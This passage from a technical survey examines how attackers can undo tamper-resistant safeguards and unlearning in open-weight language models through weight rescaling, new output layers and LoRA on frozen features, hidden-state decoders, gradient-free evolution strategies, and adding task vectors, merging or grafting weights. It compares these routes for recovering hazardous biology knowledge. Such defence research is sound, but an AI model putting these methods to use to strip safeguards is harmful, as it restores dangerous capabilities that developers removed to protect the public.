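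Rosati and colleagues tested this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it to sort news articles into four topics, then scrubbed two of them, World and Business, by pushing its internal representations of those articles towards its representations of articles on the other topics. Accuracy on the scrubbed topics fell from 91.7% to about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two topics. In one run, the scrubbed model needed 280 updates to recover. Multiplying its queries by 32 and dividing its keys by 32 left its outputs unchanged but reduced the number of updates needed to 25.

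That comparison comes from a single run, and the size of the gap may depend on which learning rates were tried. Rosati and colleagues tried three and reported the fastest recovery, which came at the highest rate for both versions, so a still higher rate might have narrowed the gap. In a second test, Pythia-14M, another small model, took between 865 and 1,825 updates to memorize 128 random word associations, depending on the same kind of rescaling. That is only about a twofold difference, again from one run per scale. Rescaling also narrowed the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions of a much larger model, which bears on whether filtering removes a capability.

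### The ceiling on guarantees

Tests of a model's behavior cannot detect these rescalings. A benchmark score, a refusal rate or a probe of the hidden states gives the same result for the BERT model that recovers in 280 updates and for the one that recovers in 25. A guarantee calculated from such measurements has to be true of both, so it can promise at most 25 updates. For a property γ that rescaling leaves unchanged, Rosati and colleagues write

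B(γ) ≤ the minimum recovery time over all function-preserving rescalings of the release

where B is the lower bound that the developer certifies. The result extends their argument about mutual information to every measurement that is blind to coordinates.

A developer could measure something that does depend on coordinates, such as curvature, to tell the two BERT models apart and certify a longer recovery for the slower one. But that certificate would hold only against attacks that don't include rescaling. If the attacker can rescale the model, the developer can again certify only the shortest recovery among the rescalings the attacker can reach. In BERT's case, the attacker can reach the faster version with a few multiplications.

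The ceiling does not show that every model has a version that recovers quickly. If all the rescalings of a model recover slowly, a developer could in principle certify a long recovery. Some optimizers are also unaffected by the choice of coordinates. Natural gradient descent, for example, measures steps by how much they change the model's predictions, so in its ideal form it would follow the same path from either version. Rosati and colleagues leave open how attacks that use such optimizers would affect a certificate.

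### Curvature for harmful data only

*Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, July 2026) addresses SpecDef's other problem, which is that it also blocks harmless training. The distribution-specific defense is meant to raise curvature for one kind of data without affecting training on other data. A finite-sample guarantee is a statistical guarantee that holds for a limited number of examples, not only as the number approaches infinity. Rosati and an overlapping group of colleagues describe the work as offering convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". The guarantees therefore cover only attackers who meet those assumptions, not everyone who can download the weights.

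A small example shows why that restriction matters. Suppose a model represents harmless examples as (1, 0) and harmful ones as (0, 1), and multiplies each number by two weights in turn. For the first number, both weights are 1. For the second, the developer sets them to 1,000 and 0.001, which gives the same outputs as if all four weights were 1. With a squared loss, the curvature is about 2 for harmless examples and about 1 million for harmful ones. A learning rate of 0.1 is stable for a company training on harmless text but makes training on harmful text diverge.

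An attacker who trains the weights as released has to use a learning rate about 50,000 times smaller than the company's, so the rest of the network hardly learns. If the attacker first divides the 1,000 by 1,000 and multiplies the 0.001 by 1,000, the model behaves the same, but its curvature for harmful examples is also about 2.

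## New layers trained on frozen features

Rescaling keeps all of a model's weights and changes how training moves them. An attacker can also train weights that the developer never released. One way is to reset a layer, overwriting its weights with new values, usually small random numbers, and train it again. This removes any very steep or very flat loss that the developer created around the layer's released weights, but it also removes anything useful the layer had learned.

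An attacker who wants to keep the old weights can add a module, a small set of new weights that works alongside them. LoRA is the most common example. If its matrix B starts at zero, the model behaves exactly as released until training begins. The extra layers that undo SpecDef, however, only split up matrices the model already has.

The attacker can also replace the model's output layer and freeze everything else. The output layer is the last matrix, which turns the model's internal numbers, called features, into scores for the possible answers. Because the features don't change during training, the attacker can compute them once for each example and train the new layer on the stored results.

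Developers who shape the loss usually expect an attacker to update the released weights. The two-weight model, which outputs a·b·x, shows how an attacker can avoid this defense by adding a weight. Gradient descent on a and b cannot leave (0, 0). If the attacker adds a third weight c, also starting at 0, the output becomes (ab + c)·x. The slopes for a and b are still zero, but the slope for c is ab + c − 1 = −1. One update with a learning rate of 1 gives c = 1 and the correct output, without moving a or b. This works only because the new weight receives x directly and x already contains the answer.

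### A zeroed output layer

Suppose a model turns each example into two features, h₁ and h₂, and outputs w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. Examples of class +1 have features (2, 1) or (3, 2), and examples of class −1 have features (1, 2) or (2, 3). The developer releases the model with w₁ = w₂ = 0, so it outputs 0 for every example, regardless of class.

An attacker with these four labeled examples can look for the weights that minimize the total squared difference between output and label. Setting the slopes of that total to zero gives two equations:

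18w₁ + 16w₂ = 2

16w₁ + 18w₂ = −2

The least-squares solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, which gives the right label for all four examples. Computing it requires no starting point, learning rate or series of training steps, so a defense that makes gradient descent slow or unstable doesn't affect it. If the developer had made both features a thousand times smaller, the solution would be w₁ = 1,000 and w₂ = −1,000, and finding it would take the same amount of arithmetic.

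Now suppose that the examples of both classes have features (2, 1). The output layer then gives both classes the same output, whatever its weights. Replacing it with several layers would not help, because they would also receive the same input for both classes. To separate the classes, the attacker would have to change the layers that produce the features, or use features from an earlier layer where the classes still differ.

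A failed least-squares fit doesn't prove that the two classes have the same features. If class +1 has features (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class −1 has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the best fit is w₁ = w₂ = 0, which can't distinguish the classes. But the product h₁h₂ separates them perfectly, and a module that can multiply or approximate multiplication could learn to use it.

### Derivatives that survive unlearning

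Rosati and colleagues prove a general version of the zeroed-layer example, their Proposition 5.2. The model's output is Z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) stands for fixed features. The developer unlearns a capability by pushing Z towards a constant u for every input:

minimize over W and b: ½ × average of |Wφ(x) + b − u|²

Setting W = 0 and b = u brings this to zero, so no solution is better. The output is then the same for every input, so its mutual information with the label is zero and no decoder can recover the label from it.

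But the derivatives of the output with respect to W and b are the same as before unlearning. The derivative for a weight in W is the feature it multiplies, and the derivative for b is 1. Neither depends on the values of W and b, so the developer can't change the derivatives by changing those values. In the example above, the derivatives for the input with features (2, 1) are 2 and 1, whether the weights are (1, −1) or (0, 0).

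Those derivatives determine how fast gradient descent can relearn. Rosati and colleagues collect them in a matrix K, whose entry for two examples is the product of their derivatives, summed over all the weights. For squared loss with a small enough learning rate η, and labels that the model can fit exactly, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ, where λ is the smallest factor by which K stretches any vector. If two examples with different labels have the same features (2, 1), every entry of K is 2² + 1² + 1 = 6. That matrix sends the vector (1, −1) to zero, because equal and opposite errors on the two examples push the weights in opposite directions by the same amount. So λ is zero, and the bound no longer guarantees that the loss decreases.

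Proposition 5.2 concerns information in the output, not in the features. It also shows only that the unlearning objective allows such a solution. A real unlearning run that also trains the earlier layers may reach a different one.

Proposition 5.3 takes the earlier one-weight model, which recovers in a single update from a = 0, and adds a separate predictor for ordinary tasks that the developer trains only on harmless data. The weights and the output of the harmful part contain no information about the harmful examples, so this release is also perfectly filtered. A single update on one harmful example is still enough for recovery and leaves the ordinary predictor unchanged. As with the added weight c, the input is already the answer, so this model is a poor guide to how fast a real filtered model would learn virology.

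### A frozen Pythia-160M

Rosati and colleagues' experiment with Pythia-160M and news topics, described earlier, applies these propositions to a language model. The model itself stayed frozen, and recovery trained only the 4,096 numbers in the matrix A. Because A started at zero, the representation it produced initially carried no information about the topic at any scale of B. The table gives the median number of updates needed to reach 70% validation accuracy and the average accuracy on new articles after 500 updates.

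| Scale of B | Updates to 70% | Accuracy on new articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85.3% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 84.3% |
| 0.0625 | 31 | 80.1% |
| 0.02 | 306 | 83.1% |
| 0.015 | not in 500 | 66.0% |
| 0.01 | not in 500 | 31.4% |
| 0 | not in 500 | 26.5% |

Guessing among four topics would score 25%. At a scale of 0.01, the model appears to have lost the capability, but the features are the same as in the top row. A least-squares fit should work equally well at any nonzero scale, as long as the computer stores enough digits.

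This setup makes recovery look easier than it would be if the attacker had only the frozen model and had to train an entire output layer from scratch. The researchers had already trained B, and a final classifier that reads A's output, on the same news topics. The attacker kept both, so the experiment measures only how fast the attacker can recover the one missing matrix, A.

### New output layers on unlearned models

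*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests this attack on image classifiers that were made to forget one class. On the ten forgotten classes reported, the unlearned networks scored between 0% and 10%, while a linear output layer trained on their frozen features scored between 36% and 78%.

The best features may not be in the last layer. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) studies ordinary forgetting, where a network trained on new tasks loses its ability to do an old one. Accuracy on the old task fell to zero, and training a new output layer on the frozen network restored it to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original accuracy. Output layers trained on features from the first two blocks instead reached 66.9% and 66.2%, both above the network's accuracy before forgetting.

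Such results don't show that the network still stored the forgotten class, since good general features would also let a new output layer learn a class the network had never seen. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026), which trains new decision layers on frozen language models, similarly warns that the test does not isolate the storage of deleted records. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to know what unlearning removed, but not to an attacker who only needs a working classifier.

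Hazardous knowledge is harder to recover from language models by training new layers on frozen features. Li and colleagues recovered little with linear probes from models unlearned with RMU. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) got a similar result without any training, by passing the hidden states of each layer through the model's own output layer. They also trained small LoRA modules on five hazardous examples. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for Zephyr-7B without protection, after unlearning with RMU or NPO (a method that makes hazardous answers less likely), and after refusal training with DPO, a standard method.

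| | No protection | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Hidden states, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After training a LoRA module | not tested | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

For RMU, an output layer reading the frozen hidden states recovered almost none of the hazardous knowledge, while a module inside the model recovered almost all of it. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as adding persistent noise to the hidden states once the model recognizes hazardous text. The output layer receives that noise, but the module can prevent it, so the later layers work as they did before. The knowledge was still in the weights, although little of it could be read from the features at release.

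Deeb and Roger (2024) make the same point in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, that probes can detect only what is in the activations. They tested the weights by retraining unlearned models on some facts and measuring accuracy on others that nobody could guess from the first set, such as the years of different events in the 20th century. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tried that had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

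### Decoders trained on hidden states

A trained decoder can find more than the model's own output layer does. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain why with a theorem about directions that the output layer ignores. A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, and only the differences between scores matter. If two tokens have scores h₁ + h₂ and −h₁ + h₂, then h₂ cancels out. The answer to a sensitive question could sit in h₂ without any effect on the model's output. In their theorem, μ is the average position of the hidden state along such a direction for a given sensitive answer, and

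information in the output ≤ ε² × variance of μ

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here ε measures how strongly the output layer responds to the direction, N(μ) measures how widely μ spreads across different answers, and τ² is the variance of the noise. Only the first bound contains ε, so a developer or an unlearning run can bring ε to zero and hide the answer completely while the hidden state still contains it.

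To test this, they trained a new decoder on the hidden states of each layer and scored it on questions that were not in its training data. One question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John. A version of Llama-2-7B unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder for layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On WMDP-Bio, models unlearned with three of the methods scored close to zero in their free-form answers, but decoders still recovered substantial content from the hidden states. RMU leaked more than those three methods, even though it had done best on the multiple-choice version of the test.

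A decoder is a poor test of whether a model remembers something, because the decoder may learn the material itself. One the size of Llama-2-7B's output layer has about 131 million weights that could store it. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) warns that using a simple linear probe reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which helps only if the two sets don't overlap in content. Deeb and Roger considered the original WMDP unsuitable for this kind of split because some of its questions rely on the same information, so they built a filtered version.

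Developers can train against this attack too. Reisizadeh and colleagues' defense, PARS, repeatedly fits decoders to several layers and changes the model so that the decoders fail. On a test of whether a model can reproduce news articles word for word, PARS scored 26.8 after relearning and a competing method, SAM, scored 41.3. The paper describes this as a 61% reduction, but the two scores give about 35%. On a second benchmark, which uses invented authors, PARS scored 20.4 after relearning, the same as plain NPO. PARS still trains against a simulated attack, with decoders in place of fine-tuning, so it gives little reason for confidence about layers or modules that its training didn't include.

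One defense did hold against new output layers. *Probe-Me-Not* (2024) presents EncoderLock, which alters an image network so that its features serve a permitted task but not a prohibited one. The researchers tried output layers of many depths and widths on the frozen features. Accuracy stayed above 99% on the permitted task and never exceeded 17.89% on the prohibited one. This is the case of coinciding features, or close to it, where a wider output layer can't help. The figures cover only attackers who leave the network frozen.

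### Added modules and layer resets

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest published test of added modules on unlearned language models. It covers 11 attacks, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, against Llama-3-8B-Instruct models unlearned with eight methods. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, and the strongest attack on weights or activations brought seven of the eight back to between 57% and 71%. The relative strength of LoRA and full fine-tuning also varied a good deal, so a developer who has tested only one knows fairly little about the other.

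The eighth method was TAR, which reached only 36%. But the TAR models often struggled to write fluently, and they scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. An attacker who adds a module to such a model therefore starts with a model that the defense has already damaged. The same applies to new output layers. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, trained new linear layers to recognize flowers on the frozen features of unlearned image classifiers. Accuracy was 89.7% with the original network's features and between 75.5% and 89.7% after unlearning, although the flowers were unrelated to the deleted data.

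None of Che and colleagues' 11 attacks resets a layer or fits a new output layer, and published tests of layer resets on defended language models are hard to find. The argument for resets therefore rests mostly on toy models and experiments with small networks. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments with BERT-Tiny, a pretrained network with a fresh output head and every weight free to train learned the two target news topics in about 75 updates. A network with fully random weights hadn't learned them after 1,000. An attacker can therefore probably reset one layer near the output without losing much, but resetting most of the network discards the pretraining that made the model worth downloading.

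New layers also need data. The attacker in the Pythia experiment used 4,096 labeled news articles, and the least-squares example needed a correct label for every case. News is easy to label, but correct answers about hazardous biology are much harder to get. Much of the evidence on frozen features also comes from classification, where the new layer only has to pick one of a few labels. Writing competent instructions is much harder than sorting articles by topic, and an attacker who wanted a model to do it would usually have to train modules throughout the model rather than a single layer at the end.

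## Search without gradients

Apart from the least-squares fit, every attack described so far computes a gradient and follows it. Zeroth-order search doesn't use a gradient. The attacker makes slightly altered copies of the model, measures how well each performs using a loss or a reward, and moves the weights towards the changes that helped. These measurements may still be informative when a defense has made the gradient useless. Random search can likewise find adversarial images when an obfuscated gradient doesn't help.

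### Estimating a slope from scores

The simplest estimate takes two measurements. The attacker draws a random number for each weight, collects the numbers in a list r, and measures the loss L on either side of the current weights θ:

estimate = r × (L(θ + σr) − L(θ − σr)) / (2σ)

Here σ sets the size of the perturbation. Suppose the loss is 3u + 4v, so the gradient is (3, 4), and each number in r is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For r = (1, 1), the fraction is 7 and the estimate is (7, 7). For r = (1, −1), the fraction is −1 and the estimate is (−1, 1). Reversing the signs of r gives the same two estimates. Each estimate is poor, but their average is exactly the gradient, (3, 4).

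Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, use a population of N perturbed copies. In the version that researchers now use for language models, r comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the update is

new θ = θ + η × average over the copies of (Z × r)

where η is the learning rate and Z is a copy's reward minus the population's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a model has one weight, and three copies with r = −1, 0 and 1 answer 40%, 50% and 60% of the questions correctly. Their Z values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The average of Z × r is 0.82, so the weight increases by 0.82η.

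On average, both methods follow the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss of the perturbed copies. The copies form a cloud centered on θ. If the center moves slightly to the right, positions to the right of it become more likely and positions to the left less likely, in proportion to their distance from the center. The cloud's average loss therefore changes at the rate

slope of the smoothed loss = average of L(θ + σr) × r / σ

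The right-hand side contains no derivative of L, so the formula holds even where the loss jumps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives it for models with any number of weights.

### A loss with ripples

Take a model with a single weight and the loss

L(w) = w²/2 + 0.02 sin(100w)

The first term is a bowl with its lowest point at 0. The second is a ripple only 0.02 high that repeats every 0.063. The ripple hardly changes the loss, but it can change the slope by as much as 2, because the derivative is w + 2cos(100w). For w between −2 and 2, the slope often has the wrong sign. Around w = 1, it has the wrong sign over a third of every ripple. Gradient descent that starts at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001 stops in the first dip, at about 0.984, where the loss is still 0.467.

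An attacker who measures the loss at 0.95 and 1.05 gets 0.465 and 0.532, for an estimated slope of 0.67. The bowl's slope at w = 1 is 1, while the exact derivative there is 2.72. The ripple changes each measurement by at most 0.02, so it can't move this estimate by more than 0.4.

Averaging over many perturbations works even better. With Gaussian perturbations of size σ, the copies land on both peaks and troughs, which multiplies the ripple by exp(−(100σ)²/2). For σ = 0.05, this factor is exp(−12.5), or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The smoothed slope is then within a hundred-thousandth of w, and descent along it with a learning rate of 0.1 takes the weight from 1 to below 0.1 in 22 steps. Measured differences in loss can therefore remain useful to an attacker even when a defense has spoiled the local gradients.

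The perturbations have to be wide enough to smooth out the ripple. With σ = 0.005, the factor is exp(−0.125), or 0.88, so most of the ripple remains. More generally, Sarkar and colleagues prove that if the perturbation of each weight shrinks faster than 1 divided by the square root of the number of weights, the update of an evolution strategy converges to the ordinary local gradient as the model grows. The square root appears because small changes to many weights add up. Perturbing a million weights by 0.001 each moves the model a total distance of about 1.

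### Thirty copies of a model with billions of weights

The main objection to this kind of search has been its variance. Nearly all of a random perturbation to a large model points in directions that have nothing to do with the task. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the update into two parts. On a loss with a constant slope and d weights, their typical sizes are

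along the gradient: η

across the gradient: η × √((d − 1) / N)

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the second part is about 15,000 times as large as the first. Making them equal would take about 7 billion copies for every update. Earlier studies had used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million weights, so the method seemed impractical for language models.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless tuned every weight of models with up to 8 billion weights, using 30 copies per update. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 45 from 2, 5 and 7 as 5 × (2 + 7). They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning that also learn from rewards but use gradients to change the weights. The table gives accuracy on 2,000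 new puzzles for four of their seven models.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods used the same number of scored answers. The researchers tuned the settings for PPO and GRPO on each model but kept the same settings throughout for evolution strategies, which makes the advantage of evolution strategies more convincing.

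Qiu and colleagues showed this advantage over reinforcement learning on a puzzle, but they did not compare the method with supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, which most attackers would try first. Their runs used 200 training puzzles, 30 copies of the model and 500 updates, or about 3 million answers if every copy attempted every puzzle. A few gradient steps can undo an undefended model's refusal training, so an attacker would have little reason to search without gradients unless a defense had made the gradients useless.

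### Why a small population can work

Dailey and colleagues found that the search can succeed even when every copy is worse than the model it came from. They tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies per update. Early in training, some copies outperformed the current model. Later, almost none did, yet the model kept improving. The same happened with another open model, OLMo 2 7B, and with a small image classifier.

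When a model has billions of weights, random perturbations drawn at a given scale all have almost exactly the same length, so they do roughly the same general damage. Suppose this damage lowers every copy's score by 10 points, and the part of the perturbation along the gradient adds or subtracts up to 1 point. Every copy then scores between 9 and 11 points below the original, but the differences between copies still show which directions are better. In the main experiments, the update was about a tenth as long as the perturbations. Since general damage grows with the square of the distance, the update causes less than 1% as much.

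A search without gradients fails only if the differences between the noisy versions of a model carry no information. A developer who adds random noise to a defended model and finds that every noisy version is worse therefore can't conclude that the search would fail.

When the perturbations were ten times smaller, many more copies beat the original, but progress was much slower. Dailey and colleagues attribute this to ripples like those in the toy loss. Along a random line through the weights, the model's accuracy fluctuated over distances much shorter than the perturbations, and small perturbations mostly measured these fluctuations. Gains per update rose with the number of copies and leveled off at around 30.

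Thirty copies also seem to be enough partly because so few directions matter. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that fine-tuning within a small set of directions can work as well as training all the weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, suggest that pretraining leaves a model in a broad region of low loss, where random changes have a good chance of including some of the few directions that help. Both studies concern ordinary pretrained models, and a defense might alter either property.

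### Larger populations and larger models

Perturbing every weight separately for each copy is slow, because the copies can't share their matrix multiplications. EGGROLL, a method by Sarkar and colleagues, instead adds a product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, as LoRA does, so the copies share most of the computation. They report that this makes training over a hundred times faster for large populations. With the same GPU and training time, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO.

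They also trained a model with 14 billion weights on harder mathematics, using 32 GPUs for 12 hours. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on one set of competition problems and from 7% to 33% on another, but only from 11% to 13% on a third. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $1,150, which would not stop a determined attacker.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, August 2026) extended evolution strategies to models with up to 32 billion weights and compared them with reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics. Evolution strategies generally had no advantage when the model could give only one answer, but they usually did better when it could give more than two and needed just one to be right. They also did less damage to what the model could already do. On three tests, a 7-billion-weight model tuned with evolution strategies failed 24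 problems that the original could solve, while the version trained with reinforcement learning failed 106. An attacker who wants to keep a model's other abilities would value this, though the tests covered only mathematics.

Qiu, Hayes and Dailey all work at Cognizant AI Lab, so their results are not fully independent. Sarkar's group at Oxford is separate, and its results with Qwen models were less striking, about the same as GRPO's.

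### Search on a defended model

All of these studies tuned ordinary models for harmless tasks. There appears to be no published test of evolution strategies against a tamper-resistant language model, so the case for this route rests on theory and on results with undefended models. The "gradient-free" attacks in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) edit out a model's refusals or write the start of its answer for it, and do not use a search guided by scores.

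In theory, search without gradients helps an attacker least against defenses that raise curvature. The ripple in the toy loss is also sharply curved, but its curvature alternates between positive and negative, so averaging removes it, whereas steady curvature remains. Smoothing the earlier loss ½(10⁶u² + (v − 1)²) only adds a constant, so the curvature along u is still a million times the curvature along v. If u and v are both 0 and the attacker perturbs them with σ = 0.01, changes in u typically raise the loss by about 50, while changes in v shift it by about 0.01, so the attacker learns almost nothing about v from the scores.

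Rosati, Zeng and colleagues designed SpecDef to preserve the model's outputs at the released weights, but this search measures perturbed copies, whose outputs do change. Dailey and colleagues give an approximate formula for the expected improvement in reward from one update:

gain ≈ η|g|² / √(|g|² + σ²S/2 + ν²/σ²) − η²T / (2N)

In this formula, g is the gradient of the reward, ν is the size of the fine ripple, T is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and S is the sum of their squares. A larger σ reduces the ripple term but increases the curvature term, so an intermediate σ is best. If every curvature grew a millionfold and nothing else changed, the first part of the gain could fall by a factor of up to a thousand even at the best σ, and the final penalty would grow a millionfold. An attacker facing SpecDef would probably do better to undo the curvature first, by merging or adding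 layers.

Flat regions are a different problem. At (0, 0), the model that outputs a·b·x has zero gradient, and the two-point estimate is also always zero, because reversing the signs of both weights leaves their product unchanged. An evolution strategy can escape by chance. With σ = 0.1, a copy at (0.1, 0.1) has a loss of 0.490 and one at (0.1, −0.1) has a loss of 0.510. Their Z values are 1 and −1, so the update changes only b, and gradient descent can then finish the training. If the copies had been at (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), their losses would have been equal and the weights would not have moved.

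Ties are common when the reward only records whether an answer is right. If two copies each attempt 20 questions, with an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, they tie about 13% of the time. With a 1% chance, they tie about 70% of the time, nearly always at zero. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) gives a formula for the probability of a tie that accounts for how often the two copies get the same questions right. In 12 tests on school mathematics, the formula's predictions differed from the measured rate by about 0.02 on average. A safeguard that makes every copy refuse every request would also leave every pair tied, giving the attacker no signal. A finer score can break such ties, and Cho and Han note that searches using the model's ordinary training loss have succeeded with a single perturbation per update.

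No choice of score helps much if the capability is missing. The smallest Qwen model rose from 0.1% to 14.4% on Countdown, but its pretraining had presumably included plenty of arithmetic. Its reward also seems to have included a small bonus for the format of the answer, which can give different scores to copies that get every puzzle wrong. Sarkar and colleagues came closer to the case of a missing capability by training a small language model from scratch. A population of 2 did much worse than larger ones. With their largest population, 1,048,576 copies, the trained model beat one of similar size trained with gradients, but training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

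The scores also limit how much a search can teach a model. If a score is the number of right answers out of 200, it has 201 possible values, so it carries at most 7.7 bits of information. A run with 30 copies and 500 updates produces 15,000 scores, which together carry at most about 14 kilobytes, or a few pages of text. That may be plenty to bring out an ability the model already has, but it is a tiny fraction of the training text that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood.

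## Weights and layers taken from undefended models

Another model's weights can give an attacker far more information than the few kilobytes in the scores that guide a search without gradients. If an attacker fine-tunes an undefended model with 8 billion weights and stores the change to each weight as a 16-bit number, the changes take up 16 gigabytes. The attacker can then try to add them to a defended model.

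### Task vectors

Researchers call the full list of changes a task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define it as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights the model started from:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Suppose a pretrained model has three weights, (2, −1, 0.5), and fine-tuning it for some skill gives (2.1, −1, 0.3). The difference, (0.1, 0, −0.2), is the task vector. A developer starts from the same pretrained model, installs a safeguard that moves the second weight, and releases (2, −0.6, 0.5). An attacker who adds the task vector to this release gets (2.1, −0.6, 0.3), which includes the weight changes for both the skill and the safeguard.

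The attacker did all the training on the undefended copy, so it doesn't matter how hard the released weights are to train. Rosati and colleagues consider attackers who fine-tune the released weights, and a lower bound on those attackers' recovery time doesn't cover this attack. If the addition works, the loss may already be below the threshold before the first update.

Adding a task vector shifts the weights, so VAA and SAM-unlearning may withstand an addition no larger than the shifts they were trained against.

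In a linear model, the effects of two weight changes add exactly, but deep networks don't guarantee this, so adding a task vector to a model need not give it the skill. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partly explains why the skill can still transfer. The paper reports that adding two task vectors to a model produces internal features that are roughly a combination of the features each vector produces alone. Ilharco and colleagues also found that the vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and they suspect that this is why the vectors interfere so little.

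"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested adding task vectors on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight tasks such as recognizing traffic signs. Adding two task vectors produced a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models. Adding all eight gave 91.2% of the accuracy of eight specialized models.

Subtracting a task vector can also change a model's behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, its share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Task vector arithmetic can therefore install a safeguard or weaken one.

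### Merging models

Merging, a routine step in model development, combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. An equal average of two models with the same ancestor gives the ancestor's weights plus half of each task vector. *Soro* (2026) built a Tajik chatbot by training Google's Gemma 3 further on Tajik, then averaging the result with Google's own chat version. A mixture of about 80% Soro and 20% Gemma worked best, because the small share of Gemma helped the model recover its general abilities.

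Merging can dilute safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models, which were pretrained but had no instruction or safety training. As the share of base weights grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base models' level. In *AlignMerge* (2025), simple merging sometimes produced models that leaked technical hints in response to harmful requests but did worse on ordinary tasks, which makes them less useful to an attacker. The outcome depends on what goes into the merge. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, merging can also repair safety behavior that fine-tuning has damaged.

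These experiments used models with ordinary safety training. Nobody seems to have published a test that adds a harmful task vector to a language model with a tamper-resistant safeguard. The claim that this would work is an inference from the arithmetic and from results on undefended models.

### Grafting a few weights

An attacker may not need the whole task vector. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, copied a small set of weights from a fine-tuned model into its pretrained ancestor, which they call grafting:

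grafted weights = γ × θ_ft + (1 − γ) × θ_pre

The mask γ is 1 for each copied weight and 0 for the rest. In the three-weight example, a mask of (1, 0, 0) gives (2.1, −1, 0.5).

One study fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 classification tasks. Copying at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights, fewer than 8,500 numbers, into the original model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the fine-tuned model scored 92.3% and the model with the copied weights scored 92.4%. Accuracy fell more on tasks that compare two sentences, by an average of 3.4 points.

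The researchers used a short training run to find a mask for choosing which weights to copy, which worked much better than copying the weights that had moved most. Sparse grafts failed when they fine-tuned with AdamW, unless they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. An attacker could do all of this on the undefended copy.

Grafting weights into a defended model would change very little of it, which should help preserve its other abilities. But if a safeguard depends on many weights, replacing a few thousand may not remove it. Panigrahi and colleagues grafted classification skills from fine-tuned models into the pre-trained models they came from, so their results don't show whether a graft can override a safeguard.

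### Joining layers from two models

Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small new layer, which converts the first network's features into a form the second can use. Without this layer, stitching fails even between networks that differ only in the order of their internal units, as *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out. Researchers usually freeze both networks and train only the new layer. If that layer is linear, they can also compute it by least squares, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

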